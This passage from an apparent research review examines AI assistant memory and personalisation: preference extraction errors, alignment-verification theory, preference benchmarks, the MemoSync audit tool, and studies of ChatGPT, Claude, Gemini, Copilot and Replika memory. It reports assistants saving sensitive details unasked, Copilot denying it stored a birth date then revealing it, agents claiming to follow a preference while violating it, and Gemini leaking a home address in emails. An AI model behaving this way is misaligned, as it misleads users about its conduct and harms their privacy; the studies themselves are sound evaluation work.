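The researchers used a language model to measure how similar in meaning the edited text was to the original. They counted text as retained if the similarity was above 95%, reworded if it was between 60% and 95%, and pruned if it was below 60%. Users pruned more than half of the text about their long-term dislikes but retained nearly two thirds of the sentences about their long-term likes. They tended to reword descriptions of their recent interests rather than delete them. This pattern is plausible, since a low rating may reflect a bad film and not a dislike of its subject. The measure is crude,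 though, because deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but may barely change its similarity score.

Rewording and pruning peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the summaries and the users' own views were converging, but a loss of interest could produce the same pattern. Users had some reason to lose interest, because correcting a summary made it more accurate but didn't change which films MovieLens recommended.

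The researchers invited the 216 editors to take a survey, and 26 completed it. On average, they reported that the summaries did little to help them understand their preferences. Some complained that the model drew very specific conclusions from a few films, or that it named directors they didn't know. So a summary can pass the researchers' check and still seem wrong to the person it describes. The survey can't show how often this happens, because so few people responded and all of them had already chosen to edit.

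### Where errors enter a chatbot's record

A chatbot's evidence about its user is messier than film ratings. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 conversations from 50 real users and divided personalisation into three stages. A model first extracts attributes of the user, such as "prefers bullet points", from past conversations, then selects those relevant to a new request, and finally writes a response that uses them. Three paid raters judged each stage.

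| Stage | Human judgements | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting attributes | 5,949 | Raters found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than simulated |
| Choosing relevant attributes | 11,919 | Models selected 40% to 60% of the attributes; each rater selected about 20% |
| Writing the response | 1,101 | Raters judged 54.6% of personalised responses no better than generic ones |

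At the first stage, the raters judged 1,983 attributes from 47 real users and 30 simulated ones. They marked 1,225 (62%) as uncertain or wrong, which seems to include any attribute that even one rater doubted. GPT-5.4 sorted these cases by cause. It classed 54% as overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" after one request for a translation. Another 20% lacked evidence, and 16% treated details of a task as facts about the user, such as "five years of marketing experience" from a fictional cover letter.

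Many of these errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the ratings. In a test, it detected 93% of the problem attributes, but about four in ten of the attributes it flagged were fine. When the extraction model revised the flagged attributes, the acceptance rate rose from 58% to above 90% in a trial of 250.

Choosing which attributes to use proved harder. For all five language models tested, most raters rejected more than 60% of the attributes that the model had selected as relevant. A smaller model, for example, selected "a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After training on the raters' judgements, it no longer selected that attribute. Raters agreed with 61% of its selections, up from 27%, but it found only 67% of the relevant attributes, down from 94%.

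The five models also agreed more with one another than with the raters, so taking a majority vote among several models would not have revealed the problem. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which defined an attribute as relevant if it would affect the response in any way. The models may have applied this definition more literally than the raters did.

For the last stage, the researchers supplied only attributes that most raters had considered relevant, which removed errors from the earlier stages. The average rating was still 3.2 on a five-point scale where 3 means no preference, so personalisation helped only slightly on average. Language models that judged the same responses gave averages between 3.4 and 4.0. The strongest correlation between a model's ratings and the raters' average was only 0.38, but the raters' correlation with one another was about 0.33, which suggests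 that they often shared no standard for a model to match.

None of the raters was the user being described. They could judge whether a conversation supported "is learning French", but the user might have been learning French for years and mentioned it only once. So Zhang and colleagues measured whether the evidence supports the record, as the MovieLens researchers did with their topics. Judging descriptive accuracy requires some evidence from the user.

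### When approval and behaviour disagree

That evidence can come from her approval of the description, her later choices, or her judgement after she has seen concrete cases and had time to think.

| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| She approves the description | False statements about things she knows and cares about | Vague wording, omissions, habits she isn't aware of |
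| The description predicts held-out choices | Statements that don't fit what she does, and vague ones that predict nothing | Choices that someone else influenced, and situations that haven't come up |
| She still approves after reflection | Hasty approval, and rules whose consequences she hadn't considered | Changes of view that the presentation of the cases caused |

These tests can give different results. In the film experiment in *From Weights to Words*, people preferred profiles that predicted their choices no better than the alternatives. Similarly, the traveller might approve the sentence "price is not very important to her" even though she took the cheapest flight on nine of her last ten trips.

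There is a good case for trusting her bookings over the sentence she approved, because she paid for the flights but gave up nothing to approve the sentence. Hall and colleagues note that economists have often dismissed stated preferences altogether in favour of what people do in markets. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that a confident explanation of a choice can be a poor guide to why someone made it. An assistant that trusted her approval might buy tickets at prices she would never have paid.

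One argument for the traveller's authority is that her bookings don't show why she made them. Her employer may have insisted on the cheapest fare, much as the MovieLens user's companions may have picked the films. Even a correct prediction of what she will book may not describe a preference she wants an assistant to act on. Software trained on the stocking experiment could learn to predict that shoppers take the pair on the right, but shoppers would reject "prefers stockings on the right" as a description of their taste. They would be wrong about what had influenced them, but right that they don't want an assistant to shop that way.

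Choice blindness also weakens the behavioural evidence. If a person chooses one photograph and seconds later accepts the other as her choice, the original choice may not have expressed much of a preference. Grassi and colleagues found that people objected less often to a swap when they had been unsure of their choice, and some said the options were about equal. Held-out choices like these are a poor test of whether a description is right.

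Reflection might settle the disagreement, but asking the traveller for her reasons isn't enough, because Johansson and colleagues' participants readily gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected. Sun and colleagues compared what four MovieLens users wrote about their taste before and after the study. The later descriptions tended to be more specific. One user first wrote about "phases of watching different genres", and later about choosing between mainstream comedy, suspense and a particular foreign director's work, depending on mood. The researchers didn't test whether the new descriptions predicted the users' ratings better. A stronger test would be to show the traveller her nine cheap bookings next to the sentence about price and ask her, in neutral words, what explains them.

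If a user says she cares little about price but usually books the cheapest flight, what to conclude depends on the kind of statement in the record. "Usually books the cheapest flight" describes her behaviour, and her bookings show that it is true whatever she believes. "Cares little about price" describes what she wants. Her bookings are evidence against it, but she may be able to explain them. "Don't choose a flight just because it is cheap" is an instruction, so it can't be inaccurate, and she decides what it should say.

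If her employer required the cheap fares, the assistant should keep the sentence about price and apply it to the trips she pays for. If she is surprised by the pattern and decides she does care about price, the assistant should change the sentence. If she regrets the cheap flights and wants to stop taking them, it should store that instruction, even though it will predict her past choices badly. Until she says which of these is true, the assistant should ask before buying an expensive ticket based on a sentence she once approved.

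## How can one test that an assistant acts on the stated preferences?

Once the traveller has settled what her record should say, she still has to find out whether the assistant follows it. She could watch its bookings, but she flies too rarely to learn much that way. A short test would be quicker, if its questions distinguish assistants that share her preferences from those that don't.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a test can show with certainty whether an agent's choices are good enough by the tester's standards. They compare such a test to a driving test, a fixed set of questions that a person can put to any agent. The tester doesn't have to reconstruct everything the agent wants.

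### Three questions for a flight assistant

Brown and colleagues call an agent aligned within a tolerance ε if, in every situation s,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the best result achievable from s, measured by the user's scores, and V(s) is the result the agent achieves. When ε is 0, the alignment is exact. If each booking is a single choice, the result is the score of the chosen flight. The traveller's weights are (−1, 2, 2), so one point is worth $100 to her, and a tolerance of ε = 0.5 allows bookings up to $50 worse than the best available.

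Suppose the assistant has its own weights, w′, on the same three features and always takes the flight with the higher score. For any two flights, let d be the features of the one she prefers minus the features of the other. The assistant agrees with her if

w′ · d > 0

which means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. If one plots every possible set of three weights as a point in space, each question divides that space with a flat plane. All the weights on one side, called a half-space, give her answer.

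The table applies this to two faulty assistants. A positive number means that the assistant makes her choice.

| Her choice | d | Traveller (−1, 2, 2) | Assistant (−1, 4, 0) | Assistant (−0.1, 0.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A 10:00 nonstop over a 06:00 one-stop that is $300 cheaper | (3, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2. A 10:00 one-stop over a 06:00 nonstop that costs $100 more | (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1.9 |
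| 3. A 06:00 flight over a 10:00 flight on the same route that costs $500 more | (−5, 0, −1) | 3 | 5 | −1.5 |

The assistant that ignores departure times passes the first question and fails the second. The other assistant values a late departure at $2,000, ten times as much as she does, yet it fails only the third question. If it paid the extra $500, she would lose 3 points, which she values at $300.

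The third question excludes every assistant that values a late departure at $500 or more. It also excludes assistants that prefer high prices, such as one with the weights (1, 0, 3), which passes the first two questions. An assistant that passes all three must value a late departure at between $100 and $500. These answers already imply that it prefers to leave late when the price and route are the same, so a question about that would be redundant. Brown and colleagues remove such questions by using linear programming to search for weights that would pass the remaining questions but fail the one being checked.

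An assistant with the weights (−1, −1, 4.5) passes all three questions but would still pay up to $100 extra to have a stop. A fourth question, about a nonstop and a one-stop at the same price and hour, would reveal this. If fares can take any value, no finite list of such questions can establish exact alignment, which is one reason to allow a tolerance. An assistant that values a late departure at $210 instead of $200, but otherwise matches her preferences, chooses wrongly only when the price difference falls between those two figures, so a mistake costs her at most $10.

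For a fixed set of situations, Brown and colleagues prove that an agent is exactly aligned if its weights lie in the correct half-space for every pair of a best action and a worse one. When decisions take many steps, d is the difference between the features that the agent can expect to accumulate after each action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the traveller likes two flights equally, an assistant that books one of them but ranks the other below a bad flight fails the test even though it serves her perfectly.

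### Why watching actions is not enough

How many questions the tester needs depends on what she can find out about the agent.

| What the tester can query | How she uses the answer | Queries needed for exact verification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | Puts them into every inequality | 1 |
| The agent's score for a single option | Solves equations to recover the weights | At most one per feature, so 3 for the flights |
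| The long-run value the agent expects from a situation or action | Works back to the scores, then to the weights | More than for scores, depending on how many situations can follow an action |
| Which of two options the agent prefers | Compares it with her own preference | Enough to cover the half-spaces; a logarithmic number of random comparisons gives an accurate approximation |
| Only the action it takes | Checks whether the action is one of the best | No finite number is enough |

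The last row holds even in a small world with few situations. Imagine an assistant that books flights by tossing a coin. It passes the three-question test one time in eight and a twenty-question test about one time in a million. Longer tests make a lucky pass less likely but never impossible. An assistant whose weights are all zero can also pass by luck, because it is indifferent between any two flights and may happen to book the right one. It would fail if it truthfully reported that it had no preferences. The tester could also be certain if she could see the probability of every action in every situation, but a user rarely can.

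Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries are enough to verify alignment within a tolerance across an unlimited family of environments that share the same situations and the same user's scores. But each query is very large, because the tester has to design an artificial environment and then see what the agent would do in every situation.

The method offers the agent gambles. The user's scores are first rescaled so that her best flight scores 1 and her worst scores 0. Suppose another flight scores 0.6. In the first environment, the agent can keep that flight or accept a lottery with a 55% chance of the best flight and a 45% chance of the worst. In the second, the chance of the best flight is 65%. The agent should keep the flight in the first environment and take the lottery in the second. An agent that does both must score the flight between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same scale. If that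 holds for every flight, a wrong choice between any two of them lowers the user's score by at most 0.1. With 1,024 kinds of flight, the "two queries" contain 2,044 separate decisions. The proof no longer needs a linear reward, but the agent must still be rational, and the tester must know her own score for every flight.

### How the tests did in experiments

In simulated grid worlds, the tests that used an agent's weights or its answers to preference questions made no errors, as the theory predicts. In one world, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One checked that it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

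When the testers could see only an agent's actions, they used three rules of thumb to choose which situations to check. The simplest, checking situations in which the best action is much better than the average one, produced many redundant questions. A method borrowed from machine teaching, which picks the most instructive sequences of actions, was almost always right but still needed quite a few questions. Checking only the situations that produced the non-redundant half-spaces needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents.

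A driving simulator provided a harder case, because the testers had to estimate the user's weights from her choices between pairs of manoeuvres. They tried many combinations of tolerance and number of answers with a simulated user. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions that the user had answered. A candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the true reward function on a pool of over 1,000 similar questions, excluding those where the options were too close to matter. The experiment therefore shows that six questions can replace a much larger set, but it doesn't show that the car would drive well.

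In a pilot with human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy fell to 72% at the best of the tolerances they tried. Guessing would give about 50%, since they had aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned candidates. They decided whether each candidate was really aligned by judging whether a trajectory it favoured seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a car can look sensible on one stretch of road and behave badly in a rare situation.

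The guarantees rest on the assumptions that the agent acts rationally on some reward function, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the tester and the agent share those features. Brown and colleagues defend the last two by noting that a feature can be as complicated as the output of a neural network, and that some robots can detect when they lack a feature and ask about it. But suppose a flight assistant also gives two points to any airline that pays its developer a commission. If both flights in every question are on the same airline, the assistant passes the whole test, then books the wrong flight whenever those two points outweigh the better flight's small advantage.

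### Testing language models over long conversations

A language model doesn't fit any of these assumptions well. It may book a late flight in one conversation and a dawn flight in another because the user worded her request differently. Nobody can list all the features that influence its choices. It can also report a preference for one flight and then book the other, so its reported preferences are weaker evidence of how it will act than the proofs assume. Researchers therefore test language models on a large sample of cases and report how often the models succeed.

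*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark built from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. Each preference appears in three forms: a direct statement, a choice between options, and a remark in a longer conversation about something else. The researchers wrote the requests so that an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. This serves the same purpose as the third flight question, because if any assistant would handle a request well, a good answer doesn't show that the assistant used the preference. The researchers also inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the request.

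Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked whether each answer violated the preference, acknowledged it, invented a different one, or failed to help. The table shows the share of restaurant requests that each of three models answered without any of these errors. The reminder was a one-sentence instruction to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
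|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91%, so Gemini could evidently still find the preference but didn't apply it without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped. Multiple-choice questions hid much of this weakness. In conversations about as long as the ten-turn ones, six other models chose the suitable one of four options in 42% to 74% of cases without a reminder, although most models scored below 10% when they had to write their own answer.

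Reminders and similar prompts reduced one kind of error but exposed others. More answers acknowledged the right preference and then contradicted it. For example, an assistant might write "since you dislike early starts" and then list a 06:00 booking. This may be the most misleading failure for a user, because the answer reads as though the assistant had followed her record. Some models also invented preferences or declined to answer.

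These models date from 2024. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on RealPref, a benchmark of 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these appear in the user's conversations, in one of four forms ranging from a plain statement to hints spread over several sessions. The other three never appear, but the model could infer them. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for environmental reasons may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The conversations run from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 rates each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality.

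GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did clearly better than the other five models when they had to write their own answers, but their scores fell as the conversation grew longer and the preference became less explicit. The scores of the other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell less, probably because these models rarely used the preference to begin with. Scores were also lower when more of the unrelated talk came after the preference, even with the total length fixed at 142,000 tokens. In conversations that a model could handle, a reminder helped about as much as more elaborate methods. In longer ones, searching the history and showing the model the five most relevant turns worked better. All the models did worse on inferred preferences than on expressed ones.

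RealPref also shows that a test can overstate how well a model follows preferences. When a user dislikes something, three of the four options in a multiple-choice question share the disliked quality, so a model can choose correctly by picking the odd one out, without knowing anything about the user. Guo and colleagues therefore also showed models one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, and scores dropped closer to chance. The awareness rating has a different weakness. It depends on whether the answer mentions the preference, so an assistant that books the right flight without mentioning the preference would lose points.

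Both benchmarks test whether a model can find a preference in a long conversation, as well as whether it follows that preference. An assistant with a short written record can read it before every answer, which is closer to the reminder condition. For such an assistant, the 7% scores are too pessimistic, and the contradictions that remained after a reminder are more relevant. The users in RealPref are synthetic and the researchers ran each test once, so small differences between the models it tested mean little.

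### Auditing each stored item

A benchmark score describes a model in general, so a user can't learn from it whether her assistant followed her record on a particular occasion. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question for developers who use coding agents. Of the 12 developers they interviewed first, 11 could not tell whether an agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular item in its memory. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, which tests its recall but not its behaviour. One described an agent that apologised for breaking a rule and then broke it again.

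MemoSync adds checks before, during and after each task:

1. The software lists the stored items it plans to give the agent and how it expects the agent to use each one. The developer can add or remove items.
2. The agent cites an item whenever it reports acting on it, and the developer can interrupt.
3. When the agent has finished, a copy of the conversation runs separately and compares the whole exchange with the items.
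4. Each item receives one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. A label shows whether the verdict comes from this audit or from the agent's own citations.
5. The developer can open the passage behind a verdict and make the item compulsory for the next task.

In the researchers' example, a project has a rule that prices are stored as whole cents, but the agent charges an order of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250. The agent never mentions the rule, so its citations don't show the violation, but the audit marks the rule as violated and points to the line.

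Zhang and colleagues evaluated the whole system by having 132 people build parts of two rental websites with the same coding agent. A third used MemoSync, a third had a memory that updated automatically, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent.

| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| How well the stored text matched what the participant wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
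| How accurately participants judged what text the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Average error in judging how far the agent had applied an item, on a five-point scale | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

MemoSync's advantage over both alternatives is statistically significant in every row. Its users checked their memories about 70 times, compared with seven to nine for the alternatives, without reporting more effort. The last row matters most here because it suggests that people can tell whether an agent followed their instructions without reading all of its code.

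The agent itself became only slightly more faithful. In all three groups, the finished code scored about 90% or higher for following the memories that participants wanted. The study tested the whole system at once, so the better scores may come more from the choice of items before each task than from the audit after it. In a week-long trial with nine developers on their own projects, one left the agent to work while writing a paper and came back to find that the audit had flagged a rule the agent had ignored. The developer said the error would previously have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many flags were correct or how many violations the audit missed.

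### How much is a model's verdict worth?

PrefEval, RealPref and MemoSync all use a language model to judge the behavior of another model or a copy of the same one. These judges seem reliable where researchers have compared them with people. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's evaluations by hand and found errors in 5%. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to decide whether the finished code followed each memory. For 97.5% of 200 items, its decision matched the label that two researchers had agreed on. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison for the audit that MemoSync's users see.

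If an agent follows most of its instructions, even a judge that approves everything will agree with people most of the time, so a user also needs to know how many of the real violations a judge catches and how many of its warnings are false. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 bookings, 20 of which violate the traveller's record, and the judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good bookings. It catches 19 of the 20 violations but also flags 49 of the 980 good bookings, so only 28% of its 68 warnings are correct. A warning is therefore not proof of an error, but the judge is still useful because checking 68 bookings is much less work than checking 1,000.

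The judge may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. MemoSync's audit runs on the same model as the agent and uses the same conversation. If the agent takes "direct" to mean "nonstop" when it books a flight, it will probably accept that booking in the audit. Using a different model as the judge may help less than expected, since the five models that Zhang, Liu and August tested on chatbot records agreed more with one another than with human raters.

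Some verdicts need evidence that a transcript doesn't contain. An item "shaped" the work only if the agent would have done something different without it. If the traveller's assistant books a 10:00 nonstop, it may have followed her record, or it may have taken the first flight on the list. One could find out by repeating the task several times with the item and several times without it. A judge that sees only the booking can't determine whether the assistant passed over a better flight, so it needs the full search results.

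How much to trust the judge also depends on the preference. A program can check departure times, so the traveller doesn't need a judge for those. But if she wants emails that sound "warm but not gushing", a judge that agrees with the researchers may still disagree with her. For preferences like this, the most useful part of an audit is the passage it points to, because she can read one sentence and decide for herself.

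Even with a perfect judge, testing would provide statistical evidence rather than the certainty of Brown and colleagues' proofs. If an assistant completes 300 test bookings without a violation, we can be 95% confident that it violates the record in fewer than 1% of cases, because an assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. The estimate holds only while real bookings resemble the test ones and the developer doesn't change the model. The traveller might accept a failure rate just under 1% for her choice of seat, but for a rule against non-refundable tickets she would want a program to check the fare before the assistant pays.

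## What can users of today's assistants see and change?

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read and change only some of the information that those assistants use to personalise their answers, unlike the traveller, who has so far been able to read and change her whole record.

The table shows the controls for personal accounts, based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of late October 2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (as of 22 November 2026), and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* (as of 25 August 2026). The entry on Gemini's past chats comes from an older Google announcement, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, which 9to5Google (2025) covered in August 2025.

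| Kind of record | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user writes or asks it to save | Custom instructions and saved memories; she can edit, delete or switch off the memories | Notes sorted by topic; she can read, edit, delete, pause or reset them | Saved info; she can view, edit, delete or switch it off |
| What the software saves unasked | More saved memories, or a summary that she can read and correct | More notes in the same list | Saved info covers only what she asked Gemini to save |
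| What it draws from past chats | Details that the summary may not show; she can switch this off or delete the chats | Searches of old chats on paid plans, visible in the conversation; she can switch them off | Personalisation that is on by default; she can switch it off or delete the chats |

The companies differ most on whether the user can see everything. Anthropic says its list of topics contains everything Claude remembers. OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary may omit details, including some from sources it doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can also use connected apps such as Gmail, so airline confirmations in the traveller's inbox could affect an answer without appearing in the summary. Google said in March 2026 that Gemini will try to explain which information from connected apps it used.

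All three assistants can also attach a label or link to an answer to show what the answer drew on. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's labels may not show every factor, and Google warns that Gemini sometimes displays its label by mistake.

Deleting a preference can take several steps. Suppose the traveller once told ChatGPT that she hates dawn departures, and it saved this as a memory. OpenAI advises users to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, and to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the memory, and ChatGPT may find her remark again in the chat if she deletes only the memory. She can also select "Don't mention this again", which leaves the source in place. That may be enough for an embarrassing fact, but an assistant might still avoid dawn flights without mentioning that she dislikes them.

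Claude also keeps its notes from a chat after the user deletes that chat. In Gemini, deleting a chat also deletes the related activity record, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* (as of March 2026).

### Who decides what goes into the record?

These controls mostly let users correct a record after the software has written it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated how often users ask the software to write one. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated them to the researchers.

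The data recorded each time ChatGPT used the tool that writes to its memory. The researchers found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people, and matched each one to the message before it. They searched those messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% of entries without being asked.

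The search probably missed some requests. The researchers list only English search terms, but 48 of the participants were from Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Users can also ask for a lasting change without using any of those terms, as in "from now on, keep your answers short". But even if the search found only one in five requests, ChatGPT would still have started about four fifths of the entries.

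This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which defines saved memories as details that users explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Judging by the donated data, the second kind is far more common. A user who expected the list to contain only details she had asked ChatGPT to remember would have had little reason to check it for mistakes.

Sensitive information presents a clearer conflict. Dash and colleagues cite an OpenAI policy that ChatGPT should not save such information unless the user asks. They had GPT-4o label the entries, and it found health, religion or another legally protected category in 7% of them. Even if all 84 detected requests to save something had concerned such information, about 60 of these entries would have been saved without a detected request. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the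 time on average.

The entries mostly reflected what people had written. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of them, either directly or in other words. It rated another 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in users' text, but this figure is the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. That is a looser test, because a user can write the same words without making the claim.

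Human judges may be stricter than GPT-4o. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, raters doubted 62% of the attributes that models had extracted from conversations, although that study used different models and conversations.

### Does the visible record match what the assistant can recall?

An assistant may also retain details that no visible entry mentions. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, looked for such details in five commercial products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. They used free accounts in June and July 2026, and proceeded as follows:

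1. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, from diet to medical history. They chose unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.
2. They had each invented person chat with the assistants about ordinary tasks, such as writing an email, and mention the details without asking the assistant to remember them.
3. They deleted the chats but kept the saved memory.
4. They checked the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each detail by name.

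The table gives the percentage of the 83 details that each method revealed at least once.

| | Memory page | General question | Questions about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the details, while the assistants recalled 42% when asked specific questions, so users could see only about half of what the assistants could recall. Jarin and colleagues describe this gap as visible memory revealing about 20% less than the assistants store, by which they mean percentage points.

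ChatGPT's page listed 33 details, but all the methods together recovered 67. Claude had the smallest gap, with 21 details on its page, 21 from the specific questions, and 26 from all the methods together. Gemini's saved info page listed none, which fits Google's description of saved info as a list of things users asked it to save.

Asking an assistant what it remembers did not produce a complete list. OpenAI suggests that ChatGPT users ask this, but the general question revealed fewer than half of the details that ChatGPT gave when asked about each by name. When asked directly in one test, Copilot replied that it did not store the user's birth date, but it gave the date in response to a different prompt.

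Researchers can't tell from outside where the extra details come from. Jarin and colleagues call these details internal memory, but some may be left over from chats that the companies had not finished deleting. Either way, the user can't correct a detail that she can't see. The figures for Claude describe an earlier version, because Anthropic announced the present list of topics in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* in August 2026, after the tests.

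The researchers also tested what happens when a user pastes text that contains words such as "remember" and asks for help with it. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. A person who pastes an old email to have it shortened is unlikely to intend for the assistant to store details from it. The pasted text contained only the account holder's own details, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would also save a colleague's dislike of early flights as the traveller's.

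### What remains after deletion?

Jarin and colleagues then deleted the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Gemini had no option to delete all memories, so they could delete only the chats there. The table shows how often the assistants' answers to direct questions disclosed the right detail after the ordinary conversations.

| | Chats deleted, memories kept | Both deleted |
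|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika still disclosed details in 13.4% of answers after the deletion. Gemini's rate was 0.0%, but it disclosed a few details in response to indirect prompts.

Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since an assistant can guess a person's gender or marital status and the researchers didn't test accounts that had never received the details. But ChatGPT also disclosed an approved work visa and a history of ulcerative colitis, which are hard to guess. The exact rates are less certain. For the conversations with pasted text, Copilot disclosed details in only 1.9% of answers after deletion, compared with 23.8% here, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

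The 48-hour wait may also have been too short. OpenAI says that deletions take time to spread through its systems. When a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, the company schedules what it learned from them for deletion within 30 days. The details might therefore have disappeared later, but the test shows that a user can't assume ChatGPT has forgotten something two days after she deletes it.

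Researchers can inspect every item an experimental agent stores and find out why deleted information survives. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) built such agents from small open models. They gave an agent an invented secret, such as a private code, and had the software copy the agent's records into a summary. They then deleted the original record, left the summary in place, and asked the agent for the secret. For comparison, a matching agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret.

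The model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar types of secret. The matching agents never produced it, so these answers weren't guesses. The summary still contained the secret word for word, which makes the result less surprising. The result shows that a model will readily use such a copy, but it doesn't show how often commercial assistants keep one.

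In a second experiment, the researchers left no complete copy of the code. They stored its three parts in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, the models never gave the full code but often disclosed the other parts. Personal details can survive deletion in a similar way. If the traveller deletes "has a daughter at school", the assistant could work it out again from entries about a school run and a child's ticket.

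Saleh and colleagues prevented these disclosures by tracking which records went into each summary. When they deleted a record, the software also deleted every summary that used it and rebuilt each one from the remaining records. Recovery fell to zero in every test. The method worked because the agent had a complete list of sources for each summary. Such a list would be much harder to maintain for a commercial assistant that repeatedly rewrites its notes or combines chats with emails and files.

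A test for deletion can miss information that a model still reveals. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that their scoring program couldn't read, Mistral's official recovery rate was zero, although 77 of its 104 answers contained the secret.

### A fuller record reveals more about its owner

The traveller could check her assistant more easily if it recorded the reason for each preference, such as "takes her daughter to school". But anyone else who obtained the record would learn that she has a child and when she is away from home.

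Jarin and colleagues showed that an assistant can leak details from a user's record in the emails it sends. They prompted Gemini to send emails and counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation. Gemini leaked the detail under test in 31.9% of attempts. It leaked 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address and information about a miscarriage. The other assistants didn't send emails on their own, so the test can't show whether they are safer.

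Gemini's memory page had listed none of these details, so hiding information from the user did not keep it from other people. The main privacy risk comes from storing information, whether or not the user can see it. Displaying it adds a smaller risk, because it puts scattered facts in one place for anyone who picks up the user's unlocked phone. Jarin and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk items open and protecting sensitive ones with a password or PIN. They also propose storing highly sensitive memories only on the user's device.

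An assistant can also limit what it saves. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and never saves government ID numbers or immigration status. The drawback is that some ordinary preferences depend on sensitive facts. Anthropic's example is a gluten allergy, which matters when Claude plans meals. Most readers would guess the allergy even if Claude stored only the instruction "suggest gluten-free recipes".

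Dash and colleagues propose changing what the user sends. Their software, Attribution Shield, warns her when a message could reveal something sensitive and suggests another wording. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the information to the user. This suits general questions, but if the answer should depend on her health or circumstances, leaving them out will make it less useful.

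### Should companies have to provide an inspectable record?

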